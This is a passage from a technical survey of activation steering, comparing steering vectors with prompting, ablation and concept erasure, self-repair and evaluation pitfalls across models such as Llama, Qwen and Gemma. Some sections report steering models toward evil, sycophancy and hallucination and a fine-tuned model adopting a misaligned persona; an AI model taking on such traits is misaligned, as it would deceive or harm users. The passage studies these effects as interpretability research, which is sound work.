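They train w, b and v so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. Suppose w = (0.5, 0), b = −0.5 and α = 1. A token at (2, 1) gets half of v, since 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A token at (0, 1) gets none of v, since 0 × 0.5 − 0.5 is negative.

They tested this on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and tuned each steering method until its text was as coherent as the prompted text. The average trait scores, out of 100, were:

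| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| The same with a strength for each token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| The same with a strength for each token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
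| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Testing only the mean-difference vector would have wrongly suggested that these traits respond poorly to steering. Varying the strength by token helped when steering a single layer but made little difference when steering all of them. Steering all layers instead of one raised the fixed vectors' scores by 35 to 41 points. The single vector's main weakness was therefore that it acted at only one layer. Prompting avoids this restriction because attention makes the instruction available at every layer.

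This method can only help with traits that some prompt already produces, because its training data consist of successful prompted replies.

### Counting side effects

Yang and colleagues looked for side effects that the AXBENCH score misses. Their evaluation, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models and the same kind of topics. Its eleven measures of side effects include relevance, fluency and refusal of harmless requests, as well as the tests of ability, bias and safety mentioned earlier. To combine them, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the measure's range and take a plain average:

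composite side effect = average over 11 measures of (unsteered score − steered score) / range

The composite reverses the sign for measures on which a lower score is better. A composite of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

No steering method dominated prompting in either model, meaning that none both expressed the topic more strongly and had a smaller composite side effect. The strongest alternative to prompting was Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method. At its best overall setting, it raised the topic score by 1.20 points out of 2 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

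A smaller test on 50 topics in Gemma 2 2B shows the trade-off more clearly. Prompting raised the topic score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, while the all-layer steering method raised the topic score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48. Steering therefore raised the topic score by about a third of a point more than prompting did, but lowered relevance more than four times as much. If losses were similar in the main test, relevance and fluency made up less than a quarter of the method's composite of 0.11, and the remaining harm was in abilities that AXBENCH doesn't test.

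Giving eleven different measures equal weight is arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend much on the weights. Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws had no method that dominated prompting. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, the figure was still 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one.

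The effect of prompting depends on how the prompt is written. The prompting figures above come from instructions that a language model wrote for each topic. A fixed instruction with the topic filled in raised the topic score by only 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30. Someone who needs more of a topic than the prompt produces may still have to use steering and accept its side effects.

Changing the language of the questions affected steering more than prompting. When Yang and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B the questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, prompting kept all of the overall improvement it had produced in English, while the mean-difference vector kept 46%. The vector still raised the topic score by 0.31, as before, but the loss in relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61. A combined score alone would not show that the vector's smaller improvement came from less relevant answers, not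 a weaker effect on the topic.

### Opposite results on personality

Personality is a useful test case because two overlapping teams reached opposite conclusions with similar steering vectors. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues introduced PsySET, a benchmark for emotions and personality traits, and found that prompting was the most effective method overall. Two of them later worked on *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026), which found that steering outperformed prompting in 11 of 14 models.

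PsySET's most detailed results concern emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. On open-ended tasks, a short instruction produced the intended emotion in 75% of replies, and a prompt with examples did so in up to 87%. The best steering vectors that kept the text fluent also reached 75%. Stronger steering at all layers reached 92%, but fluency fell to 2.4 out of 5. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treated fluency below 4 as a failure of the method rather than an effect of the emotion.

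The results also depended on the format of the test. When the model had to choose its current emotion from a list, prompting succeeded every time, while success rates for vectors ranged from 0% to 99%. For extraversion, a vector added at a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on open-ended situations and on writing style, but prompting did better across the five traits as a whole.

Blas and colleagues also used mean-difference vectors and scored answers to open-ended situations from 1 to 5. They steered each of the Big Five traits up and down, then calculated:

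steerability = average over five traits of (score when steered up + 6 − score when steered down)

The maximum score is 10, and a model that ignored steering would score 6 because its results would be the same in both directions. The reported gains of 3.6% to 16.4% over prompting therefore understate the difference. In Olmo 3.1 32B, for example, steering scored 8.5 and prompting 7.3, which is a 16% gain, but steering was almost twice as far above 6 (2.5 points compared with 1.3). The exceptions were all Gemma 3 models, such as the 27B version, where steering scored 7.5 and prompting 9.0.

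The designs differed in several ways:

| | PsySET | Blas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of strength | A vector of length 1 | Half the distance between the average activations with and without the trait |
| Strengths tried | A limited range | Whole units, increasing until the text lost fluency |
| Layers | All at once, or a small window | One at a time, with the best chosen for each trait and direction |
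| Tokens steered | Prompt and reply | Reply only |
| Prompts | Several kinds, including ones with examples | One established personality prompt |

The unit matters because activations are much larger at some layers and in some models than in others. Suppose half the distance between the two averages, which is Blas and colleagues' unit, is 1 at one layer and 1,000 at another. Adding a vector of length 8 moves the activation by eight units at the first layer but by less than a hundredth of a unit at the second. The second layer would seem unresponsive because the test had barely moved its activations. Blas and colleagues argue that the best setting can be a vector tens of thousands long, which a search over a few small values would never find.

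Blas and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much the calibration contributed. They also tuned steering more than prompting, searching over layers and strengths for every trait and direction but using one fixed prompt template. PsySET had found that examples made prompts stronger, but they didn't test prompts with examples. They also appear to have used the same situations for the search and the final comparison, though a different model scored the final answers. The safest reading is that well-tuned steering can beat a standard prompt on short, open-ended answers.

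That result departs less from earlier findings than it seems to, since PsySET had already found steering vectors competitive with prompting on open-ended tests of extraversion. But it does support Robertson and colleagues' argument that some reported failures occurred because researchers tried too few settings. Before calling a trait unsteerable, a researcher has to test more than one layer, raising the strength at each until either the trait appears or the text breaks down.

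Even that search mostly failed in Gemma 3 1B, where only one of the ten combinations of trait and direction, raising agreeableness, gave a valid result. The same procedure worked on these traits in the other 13 models, so the problem lies with this model or its vectors, not the traits.

### Combining the two

Blas and colleagues also combined their steering vectors with the personality prompt. The combination beat either method alone in 13 of the 14 models, by 5.6% to 21.9% over prompting and 3.3% to 26.7% over steering. This suggests that the two methods don't always fail in the same places for the same reason.

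Heyman and Vandeputte's tests allow a rougher but more direct check. The tests measured how often replies followed format instructions, such as writing a given number of sections. The table compares prompting alone, single-layer steering alone, and both together. The last column gives the success rate expected for the combination if the two methods failed independently and a reply complied whenever at least one of them worked.

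| Model | Prompting | Steering | Both | Expected if failures are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 95.2% |

The close match suggests that steering isn't much more likely to fail on requests where prompting fails than on others. Bigelow and colleagues' theory offers another explanation, in which the effects of prompts and vectors add up in log-odds, so a prompt and a vector that are each too weak to work alone on a request could succeed together. Separate results for each request would distinguish the two explanations. Combining the methods also lowered the text's coherence by up to six points out of 100.

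Some of steering's failures here occur because five of the twelve kinds of format instruction include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single shared vector can't specify. When Heyman and Vandeputte left these five out, their all-layer method beat prompting in three of the four models. For other kinds of instruction, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that the prompt's effect doesn't lie along a single direction.

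### Traits that resist instructions

Prompting doesn't work equally well on every trait either. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested 32 persona traits in six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. They gave each model one or more statements to adopt as principles, such as the importance of doing thorough work. Then they asked whether it would make other statements about the same trait, and measured how far its yes/no answers had moved:

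index = (distance from the target extreme before − distance after) / distance between the two extremes

The models were easier to move away from traits than towards them. With a single statement, the average index in Llama 3 8B was 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. IBM's Granite 7B barely responded to one statement, with indices of 0.05 towards and 0.16 away.

The model's starting level could explain this asymmetry, which looks like resistance. Miehling and colleagues designed the index to take the starting level into account, but it divides by the whole scale, not by the room left in the chosen direction. Suppose a model gives the answer with the trait 80% of the time. An instruction that raises this to 95% has an index of about 0.15, and one that lowers it to 20% has an index of about 0.60, although both cover three-quarters of the available distance. In Llama 3 8B, an average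 starting level of 72% would be enough to explain the whole asymmetry, because prompting would then have covered nearly four-fifths of the available distance in both directions.

Steering is also limited when the model already shows a trait strongly, as it was for Zeng and colleagues' agent traits and for agreeableness in PsySET. When prompting and steering both fail, it may therefore be because the trait has little room to increase.

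In the group of traits that Miehling and colleagues class as risks, the index for Llama 3 8B was only 0.10 upwards but 0.65 downwards. A high starting level is again a simpler explanation than earlier safety training against these traits, at least when they are measured with these yes/no questions. The model could fall that far only if it began, on average, at least about 65% of the way towards the positive end. Successful safety training would have left it near the negative end, with little room to fall.

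Other evidence suggests that such training often doesn't stop a model from following instructions. Developers try to remove evil, sycophancy and hallucination, yet Heyman and Vandeputte's prompts produced scores above 90 for all three in both Llama models. Training can still matter in some cases, such as when gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil examples. In Phi-3 medium, adding more statements to the prompt sometimes weakened the effect. Miehling and colleagues suggest that the cause could be a defence against jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples of bad behaviour.

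Prompting can also work less well for personas whose traits rarely occur together in people. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, where they prompted models with personas and counted how many of the resulting statements supported the persona's stance. Under Bigelow and colleagues' theory, this would be because rare combinations of traits start at a lower level, so the same instruction takes them less far. The theory predicts that steering vectors would also work less well for these personas, but the experiment used only prompts, so it can't test this.

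## Experiments that remove a trait by ablation

Steering can show that a direction is sufficient to produce a trait, but the model may produce the trait through a different mechanism when it isn't steered. Ablation tests whether the trait depends on the direction, at least for the prompts used.

Strong steering along a feature's direction can produce a behaviour through computations that the feature barely affects in normal use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) studied a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active when a question mentions a person, film, city or song the model doesn't know. Strong steering raised the share of such questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But when they set the feature, at one token, to a value near the top of its ordinary range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to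 4.2). Setting it to a value beyond any seen in ordinary text raised the share by 12 points. These results suggest that Wehner and colleagues are too generous in listing the ability to verify whether a representation causes a behaviour as an advantage of steering.

### Four possible outcomes

To compare sufficiency with dependence, Che and Li paired each question about something unknown with a similar question about something known. The model declines the first kind more often, and they call the difference the natural contrast. They then copied the value along a direction from one question to the other:

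installation = rise after copying the "unknown" value into the known question / natural contrast

removal = fall after copying the "known" value into the unknown question / natural contrast

In Llama 3.1 8B, the natural contrast was about 45 points. Installation raised the share of declined questions by about 40 points, which gives 0.89, while removal lowered it by only about 3, which gives 0.07. Their results include an example of each possible outcome:

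| What they edited | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Direction for unknown subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Direction for unknown subjects, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Single feature for unknown subjects, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The agreement features are both sufficient and necessary for subject–verb agreement. This is an example of a clear positive result, though agreement isn't a trait in the usual sense.

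The Llama direction is nearly sufficient, yet the model hardly depends on it. Other pathways may carry the same information, or the model may store it again in places the edit missed, since the edit covered only one token at one layer.

Removing the Gemma direction stops the behaviour, but adding it does not produce the behaviour. This can happen when a behaviour needs two components, because removing either one stops it but adding only one has no effect. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes an extreme case in models that answer questions about where objects are in an image. In a Gemma model, removing one or two attention heads reversed the original behaviour, but restoring it took nearly all of the heads.

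Neither effect was distinguishable from zero for the single feature. The feature may accompany the behaviour without causing it, or it may be one of many features that each contribute a little.

The directions for unknown subjects gave opposite results in Llama and Gemma, even though they came from the same procedure at the same layer number. Whether ablation works therefore depends on more than the trait.

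### What erasure guarantees

An ablation can also fail because it leaves the information in place. Jiang (2026) tested this in *Refit the Probe*, using small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Jiang trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the activations, projected out the classifier's direction and trained a new classifier on what was left. In one model, the first classifier scored 0.987 and the new one scored 0.988.

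Suppose activations store a yes/no fact twice, as (1, 1) for yes and (0, 0) for no. A classifier that reads only the first number has the direction (1, 0). Projecting out that direction leaves (0, 1) for yes and (0, 0) for no, so the second number still gives the answer.

Jiang therefore repeated the procedure until no linear classifier beat chance or 100 of the 128 possible directions were gone. On the odd/even task and a task about reordering symbols, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy when one direction was removed. Removing the full set eliminated 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%. Removing only one direction would have wrongly suggested that the models didn't need the information.

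This doesn't mean that an odd/even answer occupies dozens of dimensions, because the number of directions to remove depends on how one chooses them. In the example above, the difference between the average "yes" and the average "no" is (1, 1), and projecting out that one direction turns both activations into (0, 0).

*LEACE* (2023) proves a general result of this kind. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. For a trait that is either present or absent, removing one direction can achieve this. The paper's method finds the edit that changes the activations least:

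r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that separates the groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

The guarantee covers linear classifiers trained with the usual (convex) measures of error, on data like those used to fit the edit. Suppose three activations with a trait lie at −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three without it lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds, but squaring the numbers separates the groups perfectly. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they might separate the groups too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even the order of activations along the line is informative. In this example, an activation with the trait lies below one without it two times out of three.

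Information can also survive within subgroups. In an experiment on social bias, *LEACE* erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model from Google. A classifier then predicted each person's profession. The typical gap between how often it correctly identified the profession of women and of men in the same job fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, about a fifth below its original value.

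One possible reason is that the erasure equalised the averages for all women and all men, while the gap is measured between women and men within each profession. If female nurses are at 1 and male nurses at −1, and the reverse is true for surgeons, the overall averages can be equal even though women and men are clearly separated within each profession. This resembles the earlier problem of a trait whose direction changes with context.

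Finally, later layers can recompute the erased information. *LEACE* deals with this by fitting a new erasure at each layer. Erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, probably because it also destroyed unrelated information. A large rise in error after an ablation therefore doesn't prove that the model relied heavily on the trait.

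Behaviour can also persist after an erasure that looks complete. In one of Jiang's training runs, removing 23 directions left a new classifier at 51.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%, yet the model still solved the task. It may have stored the answer nonlinearly.

### Traits that shrink but survive

In free text, removing one direction has usually weakened a trait without eliminating it, as it did with clarifying questions in Jalal-Kamali's experiment. Some of the questions may have remained because the direction was estimated imprecisely. The directions estimated from the two halves of his data had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If their errors were independent, each had a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with the true direction, and projecting out either one would leave about 18% of the component along the true direction.

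*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that ablation partly removed a harmful trait from Qwen2.5 32B. Training the model on bad medical advice had made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions as well. Ablating the direction for this misaligned persona reduced the share of such answers from about 21% to about 10%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%. Ablating a direction from a model trained on different harmful data didn't remove the behaviour, so traits that look alike in the output may need separate directions.

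Sycophancy has been less responsive to this kind of ablation, judging by the weak or undetectable effects that Aamir and Bin Adil found.

Removing attention heads has worked better, at least for traits that a prompt had induced. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness. In both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three heads in a single layer contributed strongly to all six trait vectors. The team instructed Qwen to show a trait, then zeroed the output of these heads and of similar heads in two other layers. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge stayed about the same. Removing random heads had no such effect.

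However, the heads might carry the instruction to later tokens rather than produce the trait itself. Repeating the ablation on a model that is sycophantic without being instructed to be would help distinguish these two explanations.

The evidence on truthfulness concerns whether models can judge a statement, not whether they answer honestly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests true/false verdicts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers set one or two neurons to the values they would have had for the opposite statement, which removed 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the correct verdict. This edit is stronger than deletion because it adds the wrong signal as well as removing the right one.

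Results for single sparse-autoencoder features are usually weaker. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that switching off one feature rarely changed the associated behaviour, although steering along features produced clear effects. The paper attributes this to splitting, where several features share one behaviour, and to redundancy. That is plausible, but Che and Li's results allow the simpler explanation that the model doesn't use some of these features much. Switching off a whole group of related features would test this, since the behaviour should disappear if splitting is the cause.

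### Self-repair

Later layers can also make up for what an ablation removes. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from another prompt, then measured how later layers changed their contributions to the model's top answer. For middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logits, so removing a layer that had contributed 1 logit would lower that answer's logit by only about 0.3.

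Part of this repair may be a side effect of normalisation. Removing a component often shortens the activation, and the final normalisation step then scales up what remains, including other contributions to the same word. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that this offsets around 30% of an attention head's direct contribution, though the figure is rough because repair varies widely between tokens. Sometimes removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

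*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that much of what looks like repair comes from counterweights, which oppose a component all the time. Suppose a component adds 1 logit and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. When the component is removed, the counterweight stops subtracting, so the total falls to 0. The loss is only 0.3 rather than the full 1 logit, even though no backup has switched on.

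The researchers tested this by gradually changing the signal in the neurons behind the true/false verdicts. They found that 68 of the 81 later components they examined responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on after damage should do little at first and then respond abruptly. Of these 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. Since the researchers chose components linked to words about truth, the proportions may differ for other traits.

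If counterweights are common, a small effect from ablation doesn't show that the model has a spare pathway. But some components do act as backups for specific functions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares removing a known circuit of three attention heads with removing other sets of three heads that do similar damage. The response to removing the circuit identified its backup heads with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the response to removing the other sets scored 0.40. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the circuit's function rather than to damage in general.

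Self-repair of this size would not explain all of the weak results. Che and Li suggest that compensation may have hidden some of the effect of removal in Llama. If later layers had undone 70% of that effect, the observed 0.07 would imply an effect of 0.07 / 0.3 = 0.23 without repair, still far below the 0.89 for installation. The comparison is rough because the 70% comes from logits in a different model and the 0.07 from counts of replies.

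### Raising and lowering the same trait

Subtracting a vector is another way to suppress a trait. Izawa and colleagues used it to compare suppression with amplification, building their vectors by the method in a 2025 paper on persona vectors by Chen and colleagues, which had concentrated on suppression. To raise a trait, they added the vector under a neutral prompt. To lower it, they subtracted the vector under a prompt that told the model to show the trait. They steered at several places in the model and scored the results that left coherence at 80 or more out of 100. Some of the best scores, where higher means better control in either direction, were:

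| Trait | Model | Raising | Lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7 | 100.0 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 91.2 |
| Helplessness | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.8 | 99.4 |

Sycophancy was also easy to lower, with scores above 91 in both models. Passion was the exception, scoring over 94 in both models when raised but 85.5 in Qwen and 81.8 in Llama when lowered. This would make sense if the models already sound enthusiastic under a neutral prompt, because lowering passion would then take them further from their usual style than raising it.

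These results suggest that lowering a trait is often easier than raising it when a prompt has induced the trait. But the comparison is uneven, because lowering an induced trait returns the model to its normal behaviour, while raising one takes it further away. Coherence also collapsed sooner and more steeply when the researchers raised traits.

For a rare trait, a floor effect can produce the opposite asymmetry, making the trait look harder to suppress than to amplify even when the model shifts by the same number of logits in both directions. If a trait appears in 10% of replies, an increase of two logits raises its frequency to 45%, a gain of 35 points, while a decrease of two logits lowers it to 1.5%, a loss of less than 9 points.

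Suppression is also hard to detect when a trait is already rare (a floor effect). The misalignment experiment used the model trained on bad medical data because another model, trained on insecure code, gave too few misaligned answers to test. With 80% power, detecting that a trait has halved takes roughly 190 replies per condition if it starts at 21%, but about 2,300 if it starts at 2%. A null result from 50 or 100 replies is therefore weak evidence about whether a rare trait depends on a direction.

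Traits that start near the top of the scale are better suited to suppression tests. They include dependability in Llama 3 8B, which started at 93.5 in *PERSONA* (2026), and the nine agent traits that Zeng and colleagues classed as natural.

Even a large fall in a trait score may not reflect a change in the trait. *Personality Vector* (2025), which edits a model's weights rather than its activations, shows how this can happen. Subtracting a vector for a high level of a personality trait lowered the model's score on a personality questionnaire, but the model also began to add disclaimers that it was an AI without feelings. The vectors for different traits had much in common, including general conversational habits, so subtracting one also made the model worse at natural conversation. A model that stops talking as if it had a personality may score lower on extraversion without having become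 more introverted.

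## Evaluation choices that change the verdict on a trait

Two teams can steer the same model towards the same trait and disagree about whether it worked. For personality, two teams disagreed partly because one searched more widely than the other for a good steering strength. The form of the test, the standard of writing required, and the choice of judge and model can matter just as much.

### Answer format

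A steering vector can change which option a model picks without changing what it writes in an open-ended reply. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, asked Llama 2 7B Chat to authorise a change that would make its tone more formal. When steered with the corrigibility vector and given two lettered options, the model chose to authorise the change. With the same vector but no options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

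One pair of replies is weak evidence, so they also collected 50 open-ended questions per trait. Each question had one continuation that showed the trait and one that showed its opposite, and a good vector should make the first more likely and the second less likely. The figures here are changes in rescaled log-likelihood on the half of the examples where the unsteered model favoured the trait least. The corrigibility vector lowered the opposite continuations by 0.04 but did not change the corrigible ones. A vector for myopia, the preference for immediate rewards, lowered both kinds, by 0.05 and 0.03. By contrast, a method that adjusts selected attention heads raised truthful continuations by 0.06 and lowered untruthful ones by 0.07. GPT-4 wrote all the continuations, so they may be unlike what Llama would write.

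Free text can also hide an effect. In another example, the model had to complete a sentence about whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. With the myopia vector, the model's reply was to wait, so steering appeared to fail even though words for the sooner option had a combined probability of about 56%. "Latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%. Without steering, no word for the sooner option was among the ten most likely. Sampling several replies to each prompt would have revealed the shift.

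Multiple-choice tests don't always overstate how well steering works. Some of PsySET's emotion vectors, for example, failed completely on them. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues ranked traits using only multiple-choice answers, so their rankings may not hold for free text.

### Quality thresholds

For free text, researchers have to decide how much damage to the writing they will accept. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested several thresholds. Their own method filters out of a steering vector the variation that the trait shares with other traits. They steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters towards five personality traits and seven emotions. For each trait, they took the highest trait score among the strengths at which fluency and relevance both reached the threshold. The average increases over the unsteered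 score were:

| Minimum fluency and relevance (out of 100) | Emotions, mean-difference vector | Emotions, filtered vector | Personality, mean-difference vector | Personality, filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 291% | 349% | 24% | 37% |
| 75 | 274% | 340% | 22% | 33% |
| 85 | 236% | 321% | 18% | 29% |
| 90 | 180% | 276% | 18% | 17% |

Raising the threshold from 75 to 90 removed about a third of the mean-difference vector's gain on emotions. A much weaker method gained 6% at every threshold because it barely changed the text. Strict thresholds therefore make strong and weak methods look more alike.

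The table also exaggerates how much more steerable emotions are than personality, because it reports percentage increases. In Qwen3 8B, the filtered vector raised personality scores from 67.7 to 86.3, or 27%, and emotion scores from 19.7 to 80.1, or 307%, which makes emotions look about ten times as steerable. As a share of the distance to 100, the gains were 58% for personality and 75% for emotions.

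The number of AXBENCH topics left to compare depends on the threshold. Xenos and colleagues kept a topic only if every method passed the threshold in every model. All 50 topics passed at 1.2 out of 2, 32 at 1.5, 11 at 1.6 and none at 1.7, which is the same fraction of the scale as 85 out of 100. The mean-difference vector's gain fell from 143% with no threshold to 48% at 1.6, though the 48% covers only the 11 remaining topics.

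Dropping topics can also make a method appear to improve. Raising the threshold from 1.4 to 1.5 increased one baseline's gain from 96% to 119%, because the higher threshold excluded topics the baseline had handled badly. Averaging only the traits that pass a quality check will therefore overstate how steerable traits are in general.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on 60 concepts, such as carrots and golf. It tested four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. In base models, steering that introduced the concept also made the text less fluent and less relevant, often because the model repeated the concept's name. Instruction-tuned models stayed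 fluent but hardly mentioned the concept.

Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models resist steering. But steering that is too weak also produces fluent text without the trait. Xenos and colleagues tuned the strength for each trait, and their mean-difference vector raised emotion scores in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B from 19.7 to 61.9. On AXBENCH topics, which are closer to carrots and golf, it raised the overall score only from 0.15 to 0.41 out of 2. Instruction-tuned models may therefore resist steering toward topics but not toward emotions.

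The verdict also depended on the aim, since prompting was better than steering at adding concepts but worse at reducing toxicity. Toxicity was the only trait targeted for removal, and the judge's safety filters often stopped it from scoring the relevance of replies in that test. Some of steering's advantage could therefore come from harmless replies that no longer answered the prompt.

Many steering papers check quality with perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model. In these experiments, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with judged fluency. A passage that only repeated that carrots are carrots had a perplexity of 4.3, while the sentence "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.3. A perplexity limit would accept the repetitive passage and might reject the question. The share of distinct words in a text predicted fluency much better,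 with a correlation of 0.81.

### Judges and caricature

Judge models agree with people more on some questions than on others. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 replies without knowing which method had produced them, then compared their ratings with the judge's. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, gives partial credit for near misses and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.78 for the presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for relation to the instruction. On a separate set of 200 replies, it was 0.86 for toxicity.

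Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 replies on AXBENCH topics. The rank correlation between their ratings and the judge's was 0.55 for both topic and relevance, but only 0.19 for fluency. The fluency figure was low partly because people gave 77% of replies the top mark, which left little variation to correlate with. The judge gave 59% of replies the middle mark for fluency, so a threshold of 1.7 on its scale would reject a lot of text that people consider fluent. When several people rated the same reply, their marks for topic matched only 55% of the time.

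The judge and the human raters still rank the five methods in the same order, since averaging over many replies cancels much of the noise. It doesn't cancel a bias that affects one trait more than another. A judge that scores neuroticism too generously and openness too strictly can rank the methods correctly and still make neuroticism look more steerable than it is.

Scoring rules can also reward caricature. For personality and emotion, Xenos and colleagues told the judge to give 100 to a trait that is "unmistakable / dominant". They also told it that exaggerated text can be perfectly fluent and that strong expression of the trait doesn't make a reply less relevant. A reply that overdoes extraversion can therefore get high marks on all three scales, even if a user would find it tiresome.

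An AXBENCH example shows the same problem. A user asked for a total profit percentage, and a model steered towards accountability explained that the figures reflect the accountability of each quarter's actions. The judge gave the reply 1 for the topic and 2 each for relevance and fluency, for an overall score of 1.5 out of 2.

Human ratings don't rule out this problem. Xenos and colleagues told their raters to ignore whether the topic belonged in the reply, because raters otherwise marked down out-of-place insertions. Their study shows that the judge applies the scoring rules roughly as people do, but not that people would want the replies. Automatic measures can be worse. On Macocco and colleagues' similarity measure, the repeated carrots scored higher (0.60) than a sensible passage about carrots (0.54).

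### Models and methods

A method may also work only on the models its inventors tried. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

DoLa is meant to make a language model's answers more factual. It compares each word's probability at the last layer with its probability at an earlier one, and favours the words that have gained the most. The original paper reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy at picking the one correct answer rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. It rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and fell from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. They also found a scoring error in the original work that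 had roughly doubled the gain on another measure.

The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the researcher adds it to the activation on a prompt without any. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, which replaces the activation in the new prompt. The tasks included finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. This table gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which each method recovered a given share of the accuracy that five examples provide:

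| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search over settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Function vectors succeeded in anything from a fifth to three-quarters of combinations, depending on the search and the definition of success.

These results are about methods and provide little evidence about which traits respond to steering. Most of the tasks test abilities and have a correct answer, whereas sycophancy and formality are matters of degree. DoLa also doesn't add a trait's direction to the activations. It assumes that factual answers gain probability gradually over the layers, but Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer. That explains why DoLa fails, but it doesn't show that other methods would fail to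 improve truthfulness.

DoLa brought no gain in Llama 3 8B, but on the same benchmark Xenos and colleagues' filtered vector raised the score of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B from 51.8 to 80.3 out of 100. Their score multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, so some of the gain may come from the model answering questions it would otherwise have declined.

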